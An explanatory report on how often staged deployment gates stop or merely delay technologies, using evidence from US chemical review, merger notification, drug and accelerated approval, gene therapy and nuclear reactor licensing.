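# Do staged deployment gates halt technologies or only slow them?

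## What is a deployment gate, and what counts as halting a technology?

Many technologies reach the public in stages. A drug company gives a new medicine to a few dozen volunteers before it gives it to thousands of patients, and a driverless-car company starts in one district before it covers a city. A deployment gate is a formal point between two such stages at which someone with authority decides whether the next stage may begin. Governments run many gates, companies run others on their own projects, and since 2019 several AI developers have set up something similar for the release of new models. This approach is meant to expose fewer people at first and to let someone block the next stage if the current one goes badly.

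It is hard to establish how often a gate halts a technology. A regulator that rejects one company's pill has stopped that product, but a rival may be selling a similar one a year later. A reactor may be left half-finished because a licensing board blocked it or because a bank stopped funding it. The stop rate also depends on how withdrawn applications are counted. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews new chemicals before companies may sell them, and the counts in its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* give a stop rate of about 22% if withdrawn applications count as stopped and about 1% if they don't.

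### The parts of a gate

In an invented example, a city lets a company run 20 delivery robots on the pavements of one district for six months. To expand to 200 robots across the whole city, the company must submit its log of trips and injuries as evidence. The permit also sets a threshold: the city decided in advance that more than one injury per 10,000 trips would trigger a stop. The city's transport commissioner decides whether to allow the expansion. If the commissioner has not answered within 60 days, the company may expand. This is the default, the outcome when the decision-maker does nothing or the evidence is unclear. The city can enforce a refusal by impounding the robots if the company expands anyway.

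Now suppose the log shows four injuries in 30,000 trips, one over the limit, and the company disputes one of them. If the commissioner can't settle the dispute within 60 days, the company can deploy 200 robots. If the permit required written approval instead, the fleet would stay at 20.

These parts vary widely among real gates. NASA's rulebook for spaceflight projects, *NPR 7120.5*, assigns a "Decision Authority" to each "key decision point", sets out six criteria and requires a signed memorandum at the end. Most of the criteria are about whether something is adequate, such as the technical approach or the cost estimates. They leave a lot to judgement, and none sets a number that forces a stop. Stage-Gate, a company that promotes a gate process for developing new products, gives its gatekeepers four options: go, kill, hold or recycle.

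Sometimes one group evaluates the evidence and another makes the decision. In the European Union, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates a new medicine and issues an opinion, and the European Commission then grants or withholds permission. Many countries require a study called an environmental impact assessment before a mine or a dam goes ahead. Fonseca and Gibson (2021), in *Why are projects rarely rejected in environmental impact assessments?*, concluded that it remains unknown how much reviewers' recommendations influence the final decision.

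A gate's effect depends partly on what happens if the regulator doesn't act. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a hold, so the company doesn't need explicit approval. US chemicals review once worked in a similar way. Before Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in June 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a risk determination on only about 20% of new chemicals and dropped the other 80% from review, which let them go to market. The amended law requires a finding on every new chemical. Under the US Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2604*, if the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund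 the company's fee and still make a decision.

Conditions became more common after the law changed. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 40,151 notices of new chemicals since 1979 and 1,729 consent orders, which let a company proceed on set terms. That is about 4%, or 8% counting 1,557 separate rules on new uses that followed a review. Under the amended law, 1,001 of 2,267 completed reviews (44%) ended in permission with restrictions, and only 23 ended in a bar. Delays also became a problem. The law allows 90 days for each review, but on April 1, 2025 the agency had 427 notices under review, 136 of them waiting on the companies themselves, and it had completed 72 in the previous six months. When a company can't proceed until the agency decides, a slow agency can hold a product back for a long time without refusing it.

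A refusal must also remain in force to count as a halt. EPA recorded ten orders in fiscal year 2024 that kept chemicals off the market, and in March 2024 a federal appeals court threw out nine of them.

### Outcomes and levels

A gate can have outcomes other than yes or no. The sections on medicines, reactors, field trials, company projects and AI models use the labels below consistently.

| Outcome | Meaning | In the robot example |
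| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | The next stage begins | 200 robots, whole city |
| Conditional pass | The product goes ahead on terms that the applicant must meet later, such as further studies | 200 robots, with a study of blind pedestrians due within a year |
| Restriction | The product goes ahead for some users or places only | Wide pavements only |
| Delay | The same product goes ahead after a stop, changed or unchanged | The company slows the robots to walking pace and gets its yes four months later |
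| Refusal | A decision at the gate ends the product or project | The commissioner says no and the company scraps the robot |
| Reversal | Permission, or the product itself, goes away after deployment has begun | The city revokes the permit after a death |

In 2025, European medicines regulation produced nearly every outcome in the table. EMA's *Human medicines in 2025* (2026) lists 104 favourable opinions and seven negative ones. Eight of the favourable opinions were conditional because the clinical data were less complete than the agency normally requires. The agency also advised doctors to give the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq only where the risk of infection is significant (a restriction). It recommended keeping the sickle-cell drug Oxbryta suspended after trials showed more deaths among patients taking it (a reversal).

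Sometimes a refusal can be distinguished from a delay only in hindsight. One of the seven negative opinions concerned Rezurock, a treatment for a complication of transplants. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports that the drug received a positive opinion in January 2026 after a re-examination. A count made in December 2025 would have included it as a refusal. EPA's statistics also combine refusals and delays, since a single category covers both chemicals that the agency prohibited and those it barred until the company supplied more information.

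Stops also differ in scope. They can apply to one product, one firm, one country or the technology everywhere. Most gates have a narrow scope, because the decision-maker has authority only over the application under review. A European opinion against one Alzheimer's drug doesn't change the status of any other. Some permissions are even narrower. When EPA exempts a low-volume chemical from full review, the exemption covers only the company that asked, and any other manufacturer has to file its own notice. A technology-level halt means the lasting end of a whole kind of technology, in one country or everywhere. A gate that rules on individual applications could cause such a halt only indirectly, by refusing every applicant in turn or by discouraging others from applying.

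### The stop rate and how it misleads

The obvious measure of a gate is its stop rate, the number of stops divided by the number of decisions. For European medicines in 2025, that is seven negative opinions out of 111, or 6%. For US chemicals from June 2016 to April 2025, it is 23 bars out of 1,801 decisions, or a little over 1%.

Both figures leave out applicants who withdrew because they expected a refusal. Companies withdrew 20 European applications in 2025 before the committee gave an opinion (EMA had earlier counted 22), mostly because the data could not support approval. According to *Rayoqta (abicipar pegol)*, a notice from Britain's NHS, the company withdrew that eye-disease drug in an earlier year because it could not resolve the regulator's concerns in the time available. If withdrawals count as stops, the European rate rises from 6% to 21%. The US chemicals rate rises to 22%, since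 companies withdrew 466 notices.

Those higher figures probably overstate the rate. A company may withdraw a notice because its plans changed, and it may come back later with better data, which would make the episode a delay. EPA gives no reasons for the recent withdrawals, but its older statistics separately list 2,082 notices "withdrawn in face of action", more than the number of consent orders. The true rate lies between the rates these two ways of counting give, and a stop rate reported without the number of withdrawals is of little use.

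Some projects are never submitted for approval. EMA received 647 requests for scientific advice in 2025 and 105 applications for approval. The requests and applications don't match one to one, but the totals give an idea of how much sorting can happen before anyone applies. Fees also affect how many products are submitted. According to *Tracking Progress*, a page from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade body, submissions of new chemicals fell by about half after EPA raised its fee from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018. EPA's own figures show a similar drop, from 371 notices in fiscal 2018 to 178 in fiscal 2019. No reviewer rejected the chemicals that went unsubmitted, and nobody knows how many of them were dangerous.

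A list of cases compiled from memory will also contain too many refusals, because they get more news coverage than routine approvals. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes the opposite error, in which people forget technologies that nobody built, or assume they would never have worked, and so underestimate how often societies have held back from developing one. These errors do not predictably cancel out, so it is better to start from a complete register of decisions wherever one exists and treat famous cases as illustrations.

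Even a complete register gives a rate for one period under one set of officials. EPA denied none of the 309 requests for exemption from full chemical review that it completed in fiscal 2019. In fiscal 2022 it denied 119 of 304. (A denial here need not end the chemical, because the company can still file a full notice.)

### Deterrent or powerless?

A gate's stop rate may be near zero because applicants know that bad projects would fail and don't submit them, or because the gate lets every project through and applicants know it. The register looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires observing how applicants behave when the gate's requirements change.

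The best evidence comes from company mergers, which pass through a gate although they are not a technology. Before 1976, American firms that wanted to absorb a rival often did so quietly, hoping the two businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time the authorities noticed. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required firms to report larger deals in advance and wait before closing them. The authorities seldom block a merger outright. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*, explains that the parties to most challenged deals restructure them. The gate therefore looks weak if judged only by the share of mergers it stops.

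In 2001 an amendment sharply raised the size at which firms must report a deal, and notifications fell by 70%. The rules on which mergers are legal stayed the same. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared newly exempt deals with larger deals that firms still had to report, and mergers between direct competitors with other mergers. If the reporting gate had been deterring harmful deals, mergers between competitors should have risen only among the newly exempt deals. They rose sharply there, with no such jump among the larger deals, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero.

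Firms' efforts to avoid a gate are another sign that it is more than a formality. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), studied 73,685 deals with undisclosed prices. Mergers between competitors also jumped in this group after 2001, and by 2011 deals with undisclosed prices had grown nearly 50% relative to the rest. Wollmann thinks firms withheld prices partly for strategic reasons, since a public price can draw the authorities' attention to a deal they would otherwise miss. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), concluded that firms manipulate deals to escape review.

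None of this proves that the gate had been deterring mergers that harm competition. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected as soon as Wollmann's first paper appeared that a rise in mergers does not by itself show a loss of competition. Later work partly answers this objection. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found that prices rose after stealth acquisitions. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, on kidney dialysis clinics in the United States, reports that exempt mergers concentrated local markets and made care worse, and that reporting every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have brought benefits of roughly $2 billion for $10 million in costs. The effect may vary by industry, though. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, which follows the same reform over two decades, also finds a shift toward deals between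 firms in the same industry, but the response differed sharply between manufacturing-type industries and services.

Environmental impact assessment looks more like the powerless kind of gate. Fonseca and Gibson note that authorities approve almost every project they assess, though they often require the developer to reduce the damage. But *Environmental impact assessments around the world do not meet scientific standards*, a review of assessments in many countries, found that they treated measures to reduce harm as effective without evidence, and that in some cases it was unclear whether anyone would carry the measures out. If authorities accept untested promises, almost any developer willing to make them will be approved. Neither study compares assessed projects with similar ones that escaped assessment, so both could have missed some deterrence here too.

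### Stops that the gate did not make

Many projects end without the regulator refusing them. A court, a referendum, a shortage of money or a new government can end a project that the regulator had approved or was about to approve. Attributing these endings to the gate would overstate how well gates halt projects.

Companies filed 40,151 chemical notices with EPA before mid-2016, and EPA counts 14,206 corresponding notices that a company had begun making or importing the chemical. Roughly two in three of the original notices therefore have no recorded start. Only a small share of these were withdrawn in the face of EPA action. Most of the other chemicals presumably failed for commercial reasons after EPA had let them through.

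Whole technologies have also ended for reasons other than a reviewer turning down an application. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, and cost and fear of accidents ended nuclear-powered aircraft, by Maas's account. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives the example of Italy, which banned all nuclear power through legislation.

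The reason a project ended is often unclear even to people who have its files. Canada West Foundation's *The Fate of Projects* sorted projects in Canada's federal environmental review into approved, rejected and terminated, and found a growing number of terminations. It could not determine whether markets or the review itself had driven the developers away. Both can contribute. Korzekwa estimates that safety oversight raises the cost of building an American nuclear plant tenfold, and a utility that gives up under such costs has run out of money partly because of the regulator. Such a case is most fairly classed as a stop for lack of money to which the gate contributed. It counts as a refusal only if the decision-maker rejected the project.

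## How often do drug approval stages stop a drug, or a whole kind of medicine?

In the United States, a new industrial chemical goes through one review, while a new medicine goes through several rounds of human trials and then a review. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which draws on records from the data firm Citeline, uses results from 2014 to 2023 to estimate that a drug entering its first human trial has a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. Drugs are stopped much more often than chemicals, which is one reason why people who want gates for AI often start from the example of medicines. But regulators themselves are responsible for only a small share of these stops.

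### From the first volunteer to approval

The first gate is the FDA's 30-day window to object before human trials begin. Regulators sometimes reject applications at this stage. China's regulator approved 879 of 1,099 applications to start trials in 2020 and 1,483 of 1,830 in 2021, about 80% each year, according to *Quantitative evaluation and obstacle factor diagnosis of drug regulatory capacity in China*.

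Phase I trials mainly test whether people can take the drug safely. Phase II trials give the first real evidence on whether it helps patients, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next one. While a trial is running, a data safety monitoring board reviews interim results and judges whether to continue, and the FDA can suspend the trial with a "clinical hold". After Phase III, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. The FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", which amounts to a rejection.

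Norstella's rates give the following picture for 1,000 candidates:

| Step | Who mainly decides whether to go on | Share that pass | Candidates left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase I | The company | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | The company | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | The company | 55% | 72 |
| Review for marketing | The regulator | 92% | 67 |

Of the 933 candidates that fail, about 530 fail in Phase I, 338 in Phase II, 59 in Phase III and only about six at the final review. Norstella calls Phase II the main hurdle because it has the lowest pass rate, but more candidates fail in Phase I because every candidate goes through it.

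These estimates are rough. Each rate comes from a different set of drugs, those that finished that phase during the ten years, and Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* that this phase-by-phase method introduces bias. They give the industry's usual benchmark for the success rate as 10%. Still, failure rates have been high for decades. *Need for NAMs* collected figures from 25 publications on drugs that entered trials from 1963 onward, and a follow-up, *Six decades of evidence*, puts the failure rate at roughly 80% to 91% throughout that period.

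The recent trend is less clear. In Norstella's data, the Phase I pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the latest three years. But the health-data company IQVIA (2026) describes industry-wide success rates as holding steady.

### Refusals by the regulator and decisions by the company

The FDA rejects applications more often than the 92% suggests, because many of its refusals turn out to be delays. Of the 302 new active ingredients that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012, the agency approved 151 on the first attempt. It approved nearly half of the rest (71) on a later attempt, after a median delay of 435 days, but the other 80 were not approved. Some of the problems were fixable. *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, a review of one antipsychotic drug, reports that 15.9% of unsuccessful first applications left doubts about the right dose, and 13.2% relied on measurements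 that didn't adequately reflect a benefit to patients.

The FDA twice turned down a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic heart and muscle disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, before approving it conditionally. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) describe the case in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, written for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses the value of medicines. Stealth BioTherapeutics first applied in 2021, although the FDA had warned that its evidence was inadequate, and the agency declined to review the application. The company applied again in 2024 with more data. The FDA rejected the drug but suggested that knee strength might support conditional approval. Stealth laid off 30% of its staff, applied a third time in August 2025 and received conditional approval in September.

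Other cases are still open. In November 2026 the FDA turned down deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (an inherited muscle-wasting disease), for the second time since 2025. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency accused the company of "serious data integrity violations". A complete response letter, the FDA's notice that it won't approve an application in its current form, does not rule out a third application.

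Canada's records help show how many withdrawals are really refusals, which the European and American chemical and drug figures leave unclear. Health Canada considered 272 new active substances from December 2015 to the end of 2022 and approved 257. According to *New drug submissions in Canada*, companies withdrew 14 submissions, and in 11 of those cases the regulator had already found gaps in the data that would have ruled out approval, so most withdrawals there were in effect refusals. Counting them still gives a stop rate of only about 5%.

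Companies therefore end far more candidates than regulators do. The drug itself is usually the problem. *Six decades of evidence* attributes about 77% of reported clinical failures to biological factors. According to Norstella, companies also discontinue many drugs that are neither the first nor the best of their kind, because such drugs may never earn back their costs. The relative weight of these explanations is disputed. *Six decades of evidence*, a reply to a critic, Groenen, denies that anyone has shown the failure rate to be mainly the result of companies accepting a level of risk because the occasional success pays for it.

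### Why a failed trial usually ends the drug

The company's decision to stop depends heavily on the regulator's rules. Selling an unapproved drug is illegal, and the applicant has to prove that the drug works. The FDA doesn't have to prove that it is useless or harmful. A company whose Phase III trial fails is therefore left with a product that it can't sell, and the only way forward is to pay for another trial with poor odds. Most companies give up at that point, and the FDA never has to refuse an application. Like the merger rules before 2001, the drug gate probably stops more through what applicants expect than through what officials decide. (It can stop only what trials are able to detect, which leaves out very rare harms.)

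Companies might have dropped some of these failed drugs even if the law had allowed them to be sold, out of concern for patients or for their own reputations. No group of modern drug companies works without an approval requirement, so there is no comparison group for estimating how many. But some companies have received bad trial results when their drug was already legally on sale, and several of them fought to keep selling it.

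### Approval on condition

These cases come from accelerated approval, a route the FDA has used since 1992. It grew out of the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while new treatments went through full trials. A company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement such as tumour shrinkage, instead of showing that patients live longer or feel better, if the FDA considers the endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The drug must treat a serious condition. Accelerated approval is a conditional pass in the terms used here, because the company must run a confirmatory trial to check whether the benefit is real. The drug gets full approval if the trial succeeds and is supposed to leave the market if it fails.

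The route's speed benefits patients. Merck credits it with getting its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022.

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers all 344 accelerated approvals from June 1992 to December 2024, counting each use of a drug separately. The FDA had converted 189 to full approval, 45 had ended in withdrawal, and 110 were still awaiting a result. Withdrawals were 13% of all the approvals and 19% of those with an outcome, whereas 45% of candidates fail in Phase III. This gap doesn't measure the effect of being on sale, because the two groups of drugs differ and those with accelerated approval have already shown some promise on a surrogate endpoint. Still, the condition attached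 to an early approval ends a far smaller share of products than the trial that normally comes before approval.

Full approval doesn't always mean the later evidence was good. Some cancer drugs won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 because they slowed the disease, and later converted to full approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that a third of these drugs failed to show that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

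Withdrawing approval for a use can take years. The FDA's *Withdrawn* list of ended accelerated approvals for cancer contains 31 uses. Six ended between 2011 and 2013, none in the next six years, and 25 between February 2020 and November 2024. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found that the median time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years for cancer uses approved in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years for those approved in 2014–2024. Part of that fall comes from the comparison itself, because a use approved in 2020 can't yet have taken nine years to lose its approval. But the increase in withdrawals since 2020 suggests that the FDA also became stricter.

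Few of these withdrawals took a drug off the market entirely; the rest only restricted its use. Keytruda, Opdivo and Tecentriq account for seven of the 31 withdrawn uses, and all three drugs remained on sale for other cancers.

Patients continue to receive the drugs between a failed trial and the withdrawal of approval. For four cancer uses, approval was withdrawn one to 47 months after the first public report of a failed trial, according to a study by Hwang and colleagues described in Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). A separate analysis of five uses, reported in RAPS's *Study*, found a median of 46 months between approval and withdrawal. Doctors in that sample started patients on the drugs 1,361 times between approval and withdrawal.

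In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with incomplete confirmatory trials were past the trials' original completion dates. In 2016, the FDA approved Exondys 51, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Key agency staff thought a treatment would need to restore at least 10% of normal levels of dystrophin, the protein these patients lack, but the drug restored less than 1%. Sarepta has not produced confirmatory results by the deadline and still sells the drug. In November 2025, it published trials of two related drugs, in which treated patients did not climb stairs significantly better than those on placebo after 96 weeks. It still plans to seek full approval for both drugs.

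### Makena and the 2022 law

Makena, a hormone injection for preventing premature birth, shows how long a company can keep a conditional approval. The FDA approved it in 2011 because a small study suggested that it reduced early births among women who had already had one. The confirmatory trial of about 1,700 participants finished in late 2018. *FDA orders immediate withdrawal of only drug approved for preterm birth prevention* (Perrone, 2023) reports that Makena neither reduced premature births nor made babies healthier.

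If Makena had still been an experimental drug, that result would very likely have stopped it. Instead the FDA had to withdraw an existing approval. Its drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The company, by then Covis Pharma, wanted to keep selling Makena to women at higher risk while it did more research. It eventually accepted withdrawal but asked for several months to wind down. The agency's leaders refused and ended the approval on April 6, 2023. In announcing the decision that day, the FDA said that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. Makena had stayed on the market for more than four years after the failed trial and about twelve years in all.

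Covis argued that no other drug was approved to reduce the risk of premature birth, and that some patients and doctors would rather have an uncertain treatment than none. But the drug's side effects included blood clots and depression, and FDA staff saw no reason to accept those risks without a confirmed benefit.

Companies have contested the FDA's proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval only three times, over Makena, the breast cancer use of Avastin and the blood cancer drug Pepaxto. Most manufacturers withdraw voluntarily when the agency asks. In March 2026, Ipsen agreed to withdraw its cancer drug tazemetostat after a trial linked it to new blood cancers, as OncLive's *The OncFive* (2026) reports. The threat of withdrawal can evidently get a drug off the market without a formal order, although the company keeps the revenue from earlier sales.

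In December 2022, while Makena's case was still running, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Enrolling patients is harder after approval, because those who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo. Companies must now report progress on these trials every 180 days instead of once a year.

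The law also created a faster way to withdraw an approval. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* lists four grounds: the company doesn't run its trial diligently, the trial fails to confirm the benefit, other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the company spreads misleading promotional material. A company can still appeal in writing and meet the commissioner or a delegate, but it no longer gets the formal hearing that took up so much of the time in Makena's withdrawal.

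The FDA first used this procedure on Pepaxto, which it had approved in February 2021. The confirmatory trial missed its goal and suggested that patients on the drug died sooner. In September 2022, the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits did not justify its risks. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in July 2023 and made its final decision to withdraw it seven months later, in February 2024. The same step took 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena, according to *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024).

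One case doesn't prove much, and this one started with one step already done, because the advisers had met and the company couldn't ask for them to meet again. The law also sets no deadline for the final decision. Of the 231 days the procedure took, 144 came after the company presented its case at an online meeting.

The default also stayed the same, so a drug with accelerated approval remains on sale until someone acts to remove it, even if its trial has failed. Ocaliva, a liver drug approved in 2016, failed its confirmatory trials, and in 2024 the FDA's advisers voted against full approval. The agency refused full approval but left the drug on the market while it considered more data, whereas an unapproved drug would have stayed off the market during such a review. The FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw Ocaliva only in 2025, after finding further safety problems.

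### Can the gates end a whole kind of medicine?

All of these decisions concern single drugs. In the FDA's list of withdrawn cancer uses, PI3K inhibitors, which block an enzyme that helps some tumours grow, come closest to a whole class being stopped. The agency had approved four of them for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer: Zydelig, Aliqopa, Copiktra and Ukoniq. All four lost that approval between December 2021 and March 2024, but the class was stopped only in that disease. In April 2022, the FDA gave accelerated approval to another PI3K inhibitor, Vijoice, for a rare overgrowth disorder.

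Alzheimer's antibodies had a similar reprieve. The FDA granted Aduhelm accelerated approval in June 2021 after its advisers had voted against the drug, and three of them resigned in protest. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, responded by limiting payment for every antibody of this kind. FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) records that Aduhelm's application was withdrawn in November 2024. By then another antibody, Leqembi, had moved from accelerated to full approval within six months in 2023.

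Gene therapy is a harder test because its early failure was so public. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disease, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified virus carrying a corrective gene. The FDA halted the gene therapy trials at the university's institute in January 2000. Three years later, it suspended a whole category of trials, those using retroviruses to alter blood stem cells, after two children in a French study developed a disease resembling leukaemia. This was the closest the agency came to stopping a kind of gene therapy, and it later let such trials resume.

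The FDA first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death. The therapy, Luxturna, treats a form of blindness. The halts explain only part of that gap, since researchers also spent those years developing safer viruses and learning how to dose them. Approvals then became more common. The FDA approved 17 gene and cell therapies from 2010 to 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, and seven more in 2023, according to *A year in pharmacology*. In September 2026 it approved Fayuvi, the first treatment for children with Sanfilippo syndrome type A (FDA, 2026).

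The gates delayed gene therapy but did not end it, and they still stop individual products. According to BioWorld, Regenxbio disclosed in February 2026 that the FDA had rejected its gene therapy for a related childhood disease, a month after news of a clinical hold.

The dispute over Elevidys in 2025 shows how hard it can be to stop even one gene therapy once patients want it. Elevidys, which Sarepta sells for $3.2 million per patient, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 for children who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and children on placebo improved by 1.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. Treated children appeared to do better on some secondary measures, such as the time they needed to stand up, but the trial wasn't designed to test those conclusively.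 Patients' families considered the improvements meaningful. The FDA granted full approval for children who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who couldn't.

Several patients then died of acute liver failure. Under new leadership, the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug. Kaltenboeck and colleagues call this unusual because the agency did not follow the withdrawal procedure in its own guidance. After patients and parents campaigned to get the treatment back, the FDA allowed shipments to resume for patients who could still walk, so the stop was a delay for them but became a restriction for the others. Elevidys was still on the market in July 2026, with declining sales and new competitors on the way, according to Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*.

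## Has nuclear licensing ever stopped reactors?

For most of the history of American nuclear power, an electricity company had to finish building a reactor, and spend nearly all the money, before it learned whether it could run it. Most failed drugs, by contrast, stop during trials, before the company has anything to sell. The nuclear regulator hardly ever refused to let a finished reactor run, but about 100 planned American reactors still never opened.

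### Permission to build, then permission to run

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed American reactors since 1975. Its older procedure, described in NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, has two gates. The first is a construction permit, for which the company submits information about the site, the design and how the plant would respond to accidents. NRC staff review the application, an independent committee of experts gives advice, and a licensing board of one lawyer and two technical members must hold a public hearing.

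If the company gets its permit, it builds the plant and applies for an operating licence. This application describes the final design, and people whose interests the plant might affect can ask for another hearing. The company can't load fuel without the licence, so the plant doesn't run unless the regulator approves it.

The second decision came late because the NRC couldn't judge the finished design or the quality of the work until there was something to inspect. But by then the company had borrowed and spent most of the cost of the plant, which by the 1980s often meant billions of dollars. According to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, 98% of today's American plants went through this procedure.

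The NRC appears never to have permanently refused an operating licence. A licensing board refused one for the Byron plant in Illinois in 1984 but later reversed itself. In 2013 the commissioners let stand the refusal of a different kind of licence, for the Calvert Cliffs 3 reactor. NIRS, a campaign group that had opposed the reactor, said in *On Fukushima Anniversary, NRC Commissioners Uphold Denial of License* (2013) that the commissioners had never before upheld a refusal for a commercial reactor.

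Many more plants dropped out during licensing. According to an older NRC brochure, 126 plants had reached operation and about 100 others had begun the licensing process without completing it, "for various reasons". More than four in ten of these plants therefore never finished licensing, although none was permanently refused at the last gate.

### Byron's nine-month refusal

In January 1984, a licensing board refused to let Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago utility, operate its two reactors at Byron. TIME's *Nuclear Fissures* (1984) called the refusal unprecedented and described the $3.4 billion plant as nearly complete. The company had won seven of the eight disputed issues, according to NRC (1984). It lost on quality assurance, the system for checking that contractors had built the plant properly.

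The trouble had started with an NRC inspection in early 1982. The team found no serious construction defects, but it found that contractors had not properly assessed or documented their own inspectors' qualifications. Those inspectors might have missed defects, and the NRC team could check only part of the plant, so it might have missed them too.

Commonwealth Edison responded by having qualified people repeat a sample of the old inspections. The company passed an inspector if the second check matched at least 95% of the original decisions on matters such as dimensions, and 90% on the appearance of welds, which takes more judgement. If an inspector failed, it rechecked more of that person's work.

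The NRC's appeal board agreed that the licensing board had been right to withhold the licence while doubts remained, but held that it should have waited for the final results before ruling, and sent the case back. The appeal board described what followed in a later ruling, which Fitzgerald (1985), a government lawyer, passed on to the commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*. All the re-examined inspectors from three contractors met the 95% threshold, though five fell short on welds in their first three months. Sargent & Lundy evaluated the defects and judged that none affected safety. As the plant's architect-engineer, the firm had an interest in the answer, but the licensing board accepted its analysis.

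The board authorised the licences on October 16, 1984, so the refusal delayed them by nine months. The appeal board upheld the authorisation in December.

The Byron refusal may still have hurt other projects. Three days later, Public Service Company of Indiana announced it would abandon its half-finished Marble Hill plant, on which the owners had spent $2.5 billion. Later that week, the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio decided to convert it to coal. TIME wrote that Byron had helped undermine investors' faith in nuclear power. But Byron can hardly have been the main cause of either decision. Marble Hill's estimated cost had already risen from $1.4 billion to at least $7.7 billion, and its construction crews had routinely failed to properly repair air pockets in the concrete. Zimmer was eleven years behind schedule.

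### The combined licence and Oklo

According to the trade body NEI, the industry didn't want to risk building a plant and then being refused permission to run it. In 1989 the NRC responded by creating a combined licence, which lets a company build a plant and, subject to conditions, run it.

The licence lists the inspections and tests the company must carry out and the results it must achieve. The NRC must verify those results before the company can operate the plant, but opponents can get a hearing at this point only if they show that the company has missed, or will miss, one of the listed criteria. The NRC can also approve a site or standard design in advance, which prevents opponents from raising the same issues again when a company applies for a licence.

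This procedure moves the open-ended judgement to a time when little is lost by refusing, and leaves a set of thresholds to be met at the end. That could make refusals more likely. There have been a few, but the best-known ones were not about whether a reactor was safe.

Calvert Cliffs 3 failed because of its ownership. UniStar, a joint venture of an American company and the French utility EDF, applied in 2007 to build the reactor in Maryland. EDF bought out its partner in 2010, and American law at the time barred foreign-owned companies from holding a reactor licence. A licensing board found the applicants ineligible in August 2012. The NRC left that finding in place in its *Memorandum and Order* (2013) but invited the applicants to revise the application if they found an American partner. By then UniStar had abandoned the project, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Denies UniStar's Petition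 for Review of Foreign-Ownership Issue*.

Oklo, a start-up, applied in March 2020 to build a small reactor called Aurora at the Idaho National Laboratory. After almost 22 months of meetings, audits and requests for information, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) denied the application. NRC (2022) cited "significant information gaps" about possible accidents and how the company classified its safety systems. The agency made no finding on whether the design was safe and told Oklo it could apply again.

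Oklo then turned to the Department of Energy, which can authorise reactors for research and demonstration. Oklo broke ground on Aurora in September 2025 under a department programme, and the department approved the reactor's preliminary safety analysis in 2026 (World Nuclear News, *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor*, 2026). Oklo still wants NRC licences for future commercial plants, so the 2022 denial seems to have delayed the company rather than stopped it.

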